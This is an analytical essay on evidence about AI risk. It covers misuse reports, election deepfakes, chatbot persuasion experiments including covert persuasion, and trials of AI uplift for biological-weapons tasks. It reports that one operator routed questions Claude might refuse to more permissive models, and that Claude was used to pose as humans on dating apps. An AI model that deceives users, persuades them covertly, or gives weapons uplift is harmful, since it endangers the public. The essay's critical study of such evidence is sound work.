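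Of the retellings, the *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* was the furthest from the original. Its opening sentence described scientists using the models "to develop biological weapons," which Anthropic had not claimed about anyone. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted the company's wording correctly in the article but left the word "could" out of the headline. An Associated Press story on the website of WDBO, a Florida radio station, referred to "research that could have led to biological weapons," though it attributed the work to "bad actors." Fox Business had the most careful headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

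Anthropic was partly to blame, along with the newspapers. It listed the cases under biological misuse, in a report about "threat actors," after an introduction that mentioned catastrophic consequences. Someone who read only the introduction could easily miss the sentence about intent. People who saw only the conclusions of the CIA's 1957 missile estimate had the same problem.

Anthropic's reasons for suspicion also differ in strength. It stresses that the scientists hid their locations, for example by connecting through American servers. This reveals little about intent, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, and any scientist there has to evade the block to use it, whether to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Links to a military research institute, which Anthropic found in one case, are better grounds for concern. So is a researcher's request that Claude keep the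 names of toxins vague in progress reports, although scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

Anthropic also argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a clever one would make the research look harmless. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organization that hid its weapons work from most of its own researchers. The precedent is real, but this reasoning can make a project seem suspicious because it looks harmless. Anthropic avoided this problem by not accusing the scientists of anything.

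The company withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists from harm. That seems right, but without those details outside biologists can't judge whether the research was unusual. The company could let a few independent experts read the full files and publish their opinion without the names.

### Counting cases and measuring what AI added

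Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. For biology, it also reported finding about 35 separate research projects in 30 days of activity connected to institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science. This figure is more useful than the five cases for judging how common the problem is, though it leaves out anyone whose connection the company failed to notice.

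Larger samples can also mislead. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. In 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, the user had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. Because every account belonged to someone already using Claude, the study can show what such people do with Claude but not how many hackers use it. The figure therefore doesn't support the claim that "two-thirds of hackers use AI to write malware."

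Trends in reported misuse are just as hard to interpret, because the number of reported cases can rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse or decides to publish more of what it finds. Suppose a company catches 10 percent of 1,000 malicious users in one year and 40 percent of 500 in the next. If it reports every case, the count will double from 100 to 200 even though the number of malicious users fell by half.

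Incident reports can occasionally support a rough estimate of what AI added, if the work is easy to count. Anthropic found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A person who wrote one every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960 a day, so Claude did the work of about 175 people working every day. The report gives no figure for how much money the company's customers lost as a result.

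There is usually no such shortcut for hacking and biology. Anthropic says it tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but its records cover only people who had AI. Finding out what they could have done without it takes a controlled trial, in which only some participants get the model.

The right comparison also changes as more models become available. Some of the virus researchers reached Claude through another company's platform. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and soon set the software to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude might refuse. For those researchers, Claude's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of the models they can already use, and Anthropic cannot tell from its records how good those models' answers were.

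## Forecasts that AI fakes would swing elections

Forecasts about election fakes are easier to check than claims about AI hacking, because people who make fake videos of candidates want as many voters as possible to see them, while spies and criminals hide what they do. Before the 2024 elections, journalists, officials and experts warned that AI would flood voters with deepfakes (realistic images, recordings or videos of people doing or saying things they never did). Researchers later found surprisingly few, and little sign that any had changed a result. But by 2026 AI was better than professional campaigners at changing people's minds in conversation, which complicates the case for skepticism.

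### The warnings before 2024

In July 2023, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* reported that many experts expected a "near-certain rise in misinformation." It also cited estimates that AI might soon produce 99 percent or more of all information on the internet.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes the Forum's warning that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies." American intelligence officials also declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were already experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

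The intelligence officials had the strongest evidence because they were describing operations that existed. The Forum's ranking was weaker evidence than it looked, because the experts were rating all false information, with or without AI. They also gave opinions about how bad it would be and did not estimate how likely it was to change an election.

### The case that demand was the limit

Three months before the Forum's survey came out, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that these fears were "overblown." They doubted it would matter much if AI produced more false content, made it more convincing or tailored it to each reader.

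"Misinformation reloaded? Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown" (2023) argued that adding more false stories with AI would have little effect because they were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. Most were read by a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions. These readers could already find as many as they wanted, and having more to read would not increase the attention they had to give.

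Simon, Altay and Mercier expected better-quality fakes to make little difference for similar reasons. Photoshop had let people make convincing fake pictures for decades. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes. AI could also help honest journalists. By one estimate they cite, AI would have to raise the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward false content.

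Studies of political ads tailored to particular kinds of people had found small effects at best. AI also did not lower the cost of showing someone a message.

The argument about supply was strong, and it was available before the 2024 campaigns began. Forecasters could reasonably warn that fakes might do harm, but those who predicted that fakes would decide elections had skipped several steps between the capability and the harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged the limits of their evidence, most of which came from rich democracies. In a footnote, they also set aside the possibility that chatbots might build relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them falsehoods, calling it "entirely speculative".

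### What researchers counted

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists, wrote the Knight Institute's essay. They went through all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of known AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. For each case they judged whether somebody had meant to deceive voters and, if so, estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan saw no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, for example, and a Californian who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk with voters. The other 39 were deceptive, though four of them were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor could have made each of these 39 for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database had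 used a hired actor and no AI.

The most famous fake of the year was a telephone recording in President Joe Biden's voice that asked people not to vote in New Hampshire's January primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1. Federal regulators fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Saving a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a consultant who wanted one recording, but it would add up for someone who wanted a thousand different fakes, which might cost $300,000 at $300 each and $1,000 at $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that making fakes was never the hard part, because the maker still has to get people to watch them.

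Both men had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of election misinformation, so they were partly grading their own forecast. But other counts were similarly low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI ones.

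AI also had little to do with two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, which were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. The foreign operations were real but mostly failed to engage anyone outside their own accounts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog post on the gap between experiments and elections, reviews the first five that OpenAI reported. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

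All these counts include only content that somebody recognized as AI-generated. That works fairly well for public videos and badly for private messages. It works worst for text, because a false article written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person. Counting cases also gives a video watched by ten million people the same weight as one watched by ten, and it leaves out politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at hardening people's existing hostility toward the other side, an effect that counting cases would not measure.

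Still, finding few fakes is informative after a wide search, just as it was informative when satellite photographs of the Soviet Union showed few missiles. Journalists and fact-checkers in dozens of countries spent 2024 searching for deepfakes. They would almost certainly have noticed large numbers of fake videos, though they could have missed large numbers of machine-written posts.

### AI against professional persuaders

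Researchers can use controlled trials to test the possibility raised in the footnote, that chatbots could change people's minds, but they cannot run such trials on hackers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something nonpolitical. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

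The experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

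AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

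This casts doubt on a claim by the skeptics Kapoor and Narayanan, who had written that it would be "extremely hard" to convince people of false information they disagreed with, whether or not anyone used AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. The proposals concerned ordinary policy questions, and opinions about parties and candidates are probably harder to change.

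The skeptics' doubts about tailoring have held up better. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in which adapting arguments to the individual made little difference. Simon, who co-wrote the 2023 article, admits that five years ago he would have been "pretty skeptical" of a claim that chatbots could outdo seasoned fundraisers. He still thinks getting people's attention is the harder part.

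The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

### What happens when nobody has to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

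For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

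Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even those who did moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument. People still noticed it. They rated the chatbot more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

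The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the 21 points right after the conversation. But in a side test on opinions of social media, about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks, so a conversation shortly before an election could still affect votes. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained, and a company that was less worried about being discovered, or that trained a model specifically to persuade, might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close race.

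### The 2026 midterms

The Fulcrum renewed the warning about AI disinformation in October 2026, a month before the American midterm elections. This time campaigns did use AI heavily. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made with AI by May. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted at least 164 by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 by mid-October.

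Spending on promoting AI-generated ads reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That puts the 2024 total at roughly $60,000. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI. The $187 million does not measure what AI added, however, because campaigns pay to promote ads whether or not AI made them.

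Republican-affiliated groups bought 90 percent of the AI ads, and Republicans lost badly. The Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Tadepalli adds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas effective AI ads should have made Republicans beat their polls.

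The results make a large effect from the ads less likely, since $187 million of advertising should have produced at least one race where people could plausibly point to such an effect. But they are far from proving that the ads failed. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and polls go wrong for many reasons. An ad that changed minds in early October would also have affected the polls.

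A few campaigns also tried AI chatbots that texted with voters, which is much closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. In the one campaign for which Tadepalli gives figures, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

### Wrong about the date and the method

The forecasts combined several predictions that did not have to come true together. Cheap, convincing fakes existed by 2024, as the $1 recording of Biden showed. Campaigns did not use AI on a large scale until two years later, and then mostly in paid advertising by American political groups rather than in secret fakes from abroad. There is still no good evidence that AI content decided an election in either year.

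Meanwhile, AI improved most at arguing with people in conversation, which warnings about deepfakes had largely overlooked. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closer in October 2023, when he predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence. His forecast was easier to get right because it was about an ability and named no election. He also expected this to lead to "some very strange outcomes," which is too vague to check.

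The failure of the forecasts about fake videos is a reason to give less weight to the next warning about fake videos, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots. Tadepalli goes too far when he answers "no" to whether persuasion in experiments carries over to the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes only that AI "probably" does not out-persuade professionals in the real world, and warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its skill at mathematics or hacking.

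Chatbots could have a larger effect on elections if more people chose to discuss politics with them, which they rarely do now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to the campaign's texts, so even if every one of them had moved by the full 21 points and stayed there until election day, support among the targeted voters would have shifted by less than 0.4 points. If 20 percent of voters had such conversations, the shift would be about 4 points at the same effect size, and even half of that would decide many close races.

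## Claims that chatbots help people make biological weapons

Researchers can't directly test whether a chatbot can give an amateur the skills to make a biological weapon, so they test parts of the claim, from planning an attack on paper to doing harmless laboratory work. Models from 2025 greatly helped beginners answer biology questions on a screen, but helped only modestly, if at all, in a real laboratory. There is some reason to think that newer models would help more there.

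### An hour in a classroom

The June 2023 paper *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT describes a classroom exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories make a virus from synthetic DNA, and suggested what someone without the skills could do instead.

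The exercise had no control group. Much of what the chatbots told the students was already public, so other students with only a search engine might have found as much in an hour, or at most an afternoon. Nobody tested this, or whether a beginner could have acted on the answers. The exercise therefore could not show uplift, though it was good evidence that chatbots of the time would discuss the subject with anyone who asked.

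### Adding a control group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) describes an experiment in which 36 people, in teams of three, planned a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it. But each condition had only four teams, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

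A larger study by OpenAI, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of them with access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

In 2024 these were fair reasons to doubt that chatbots had already made attacks much easier. They are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested are long out of date. If the gap between biologists and students was real, though, it suggested that people with training gained more from chatbots than the amateurs most warnings were about.

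### Models that outscore virologists

Researchers had meanwhile written much harder tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Virologists averaged 22 percent. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of them on questions from their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had gone from below the experts' score to comfortably above it within a year. By September 2026, the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's report on that model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models had passed human experts on most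 of the published tests of this kind.

Models no longer score below experts on virology questions, so a company can no longer cite low scores to argue that its chatbot is unlikely to teach anyone much virology. But a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

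In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, worked on problems from eight sets, all on a computer. They had either access to several leading models from the first half of 2025 or only the internet. Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Experts had also taken four of the sets, and participants with AI beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

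The summary states that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This overstates the result, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI, or odds of 1 to 19, and a little over 17 percent with it, or odds of about 1 to 5. People with AI were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is a large gain, though they still got about five in six answers wrong. A review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the 4.16 figure as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

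Zhang and colleagues also write in their summary that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In their fuller account, they write only that these people gave no indication of difficulty. This is a weaker claim, because someone who never mentions a refusal may not have encountered one.

In the one exception among the eight sets, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. People with only the internet scored 0.58 out of 1, and people with AI scored 0.53. Much of AI's value may therefore have been in finding and digesting the right source, but this evidence is weak because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. On many of the other sets, the models alone scored higher than people using them, so beginners were not getting as much from the models as they could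 have.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology is very different from doing laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of how much AI helps people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

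Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods to use and which supplies to ask for. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because anyone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would have to do all three. These were keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus cannot reproduce by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

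Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The results for individual tasks looked better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, lists higher success rates with AI on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. They did slightly worse at joining DNA, where 16 percent succeeded, compared with 18 percent of people without AI.

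People with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did not succeed more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

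Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference in the main result. So few people in either group succeeded that the results are compatible with AI having no effect, helping quite a lot or hurting quite a lot. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have been ahead.

In the trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

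Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to succeed. Only 6.6 percent did, which made the trial much less able to detect an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. They calculate that the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of getting a significant result in that case.

The arithmetic is the same as for the search for Soviet missiles. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds of success or to do nothing. A test like this one has a 64 percent chance of finding no significant difference if AI doubles the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if it does nothing. If that person learns only that the difference was not significant, they should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

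Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a roughly 85 percent chance that AI helps at all. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

The combined estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. However, Hong and colleagues built the model after they saw how few people had finished, as they clearly state, and researchers who choose an analysis late may favor one that finds something. A writer could truthfully play down the danger by reporting that AI made no significant difference, or play it up by reporting that AI raised success by 42 percent. A fair reader would conclude that the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little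 but did not make success several times as likely.

### What forecasters had expected

That was less help than most people had expected. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. They surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were:

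| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A biosecurity expert might gain from alarm about biology, but most superforecasters would not, and they too expected AI to double the success rate. Self-interest is therefore not a good explanation for these errors. The superforecasters had seen models beat virologists on tests and assumed that more of that ability would carry over to the laboratory than did. This was a reasonable mistake before any large trial had been run.

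The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual numbers, mostly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed with the internet alone, which they put at 30 percent. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to what Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it is to begin. With only 17 virologists, this could also be chance.

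Parry and colleagues had also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it.

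A modest change was right because the trial tested beginners with one generation of models, and a major outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from trained scientists. When the forecasters assumed that a later trial would find 25 percent of people succeeding with AI and only 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7 percent.

The forecasters' predictions for a repeat of the trial look less sensible. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate with 2026 models was 7 percent, and half of them answered between 6 and 7.5 percent. They had expected too much from AI the first time, and then seem to have moved their forecasts almost all the way to the observed result, even though the trial's uncertainty interval included a much larger effect and the models were improving quickly.

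### The advice was often wrong

Some readers thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. If beginners fail because they lack hands-on practice, better chatbots may not help them much. Other readers thought the models weren't good enough yet.

In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND published evidence for the second view. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on joining DNA, the one task where people with AI had done worse. Before starting the lab work for this task, participants had to decide which pieces to join and by which method, and a good model should be able to help with that.

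According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had asked for the right materials. Since only 12 of them finished the task, most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA at once, which happened to include the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did.

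Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%," because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This is an optimistic guess, and most of them would still have failed to produce a virus, which only 18 percent of the AI group managed.

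The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions much better. This doesn't prove that beginners would now succeed, because the reanalysis included no new laboratory work. SecureBio has also long argued that the danger is serious, so another team should check its reading of the notebooks. But the finding gives a specific reason to expect a different result from a new trial, and running one could show that expectation to be wrong.

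### How long a result stays valid

The Active Site trial will remain good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but how well it applies to later models depends on why participants failed. The result could hold for years if they lacked manual skill, but if the problem was bad advice, it started to become outdated as soon as the advice improved.

Trials are too slow to keep up with new model releases. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in the METR post that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four leading models while it was running. A company usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and using quick tests in between. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, companies can tighten the safeguards on models they have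 already released.

That works only if a company can still change how people use its model. Once anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer, it is too late to add stronger safeguards, so the evidence has to be gathered before the release.

Companies can also read too much into finding no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped them more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was far out of line with the others, but still wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift."

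We can conclude very little from a small sample with an outlier. Comparing two models also can't show whether either beats a search engine. This is threat deflation, but it is mild because Reflection was open about the trial's limits and had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What AI adds for trained biologists

Most of these trials tested beginners, but people with some training are more likely to understand an answer and catch mistakes in it. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse were not beginners. Some of the best evidence about experts comes from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described the model's abilities and risks.

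Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 among the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the 6 people who had only the internet.

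But no one wrote a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. When the model worked alone with extra tools, it averaged 4.0 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and none of the groups came near it. The company adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

With ten people in each group, a few weak protocols can shift the average. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group that had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and averaged 5.6 critical failures. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology, because the earlier group also had an extra day to do its 16 hours of work.

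Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to explore with the model how someone might cause a catastrophe, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and no one gave it a 4. Several experts noticed that the model seemed most helpful on subjects they knew least about. One pointed out that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The same caution applies whenever an expert in one area vouches for a chatbot's answers in another.

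By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to show that its best models were below the first of its two danger thresholds, which is significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 crossed this threshold, but it treated the model as if it did and applied stronger safeguards. That precaution was reasonable, but it could easily be misreported as a finding that the model can help students make biological weapons, when Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule this out.

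For the second threshold, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace one of the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because it produced few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In a related exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much the model contributed to this result, but seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without it.

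### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Skeptics doubt that AI will create many new bioterrorists mainly because they think written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this argument before today's chatbots existed, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on the history of weapons programs. Even well-funded governments struggled to transfer know-how between laboratories. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained members, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993, it infected nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

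If making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that written instructions cannot convey, then better chatbot answers cannot remove that obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks alone, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months. By their estimate, only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest ways to cause harm require only the basic skills, and that governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe.

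To show how common these skills are, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living things. These numbers are good evidence that people can learn the skills. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone, because most of those people had teachers, laboratories and classmates, and someone planning an attack would have to avoid asking for help.

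The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard to keep cells alive, since students traditionally learn this from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. This supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. However, only about 6 percent of all participants completed three basic tasks in a row in eight weeks, with a laboratory set up for them and every material on hand. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and build the laboratory, and would be working with something much more dangerous.

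The two sides are also partly talking about different people. Tacit knowledge is a real obstacle for the complete amateurs in most news stories, but much less of one for the many thousands of people who already have a biology degree. For them, the open question is whether AI can supply the expert judgment they lack. No large laboratory trial has tested this. Righetti writes that such a trial would be much harder to run than one with amateurs, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

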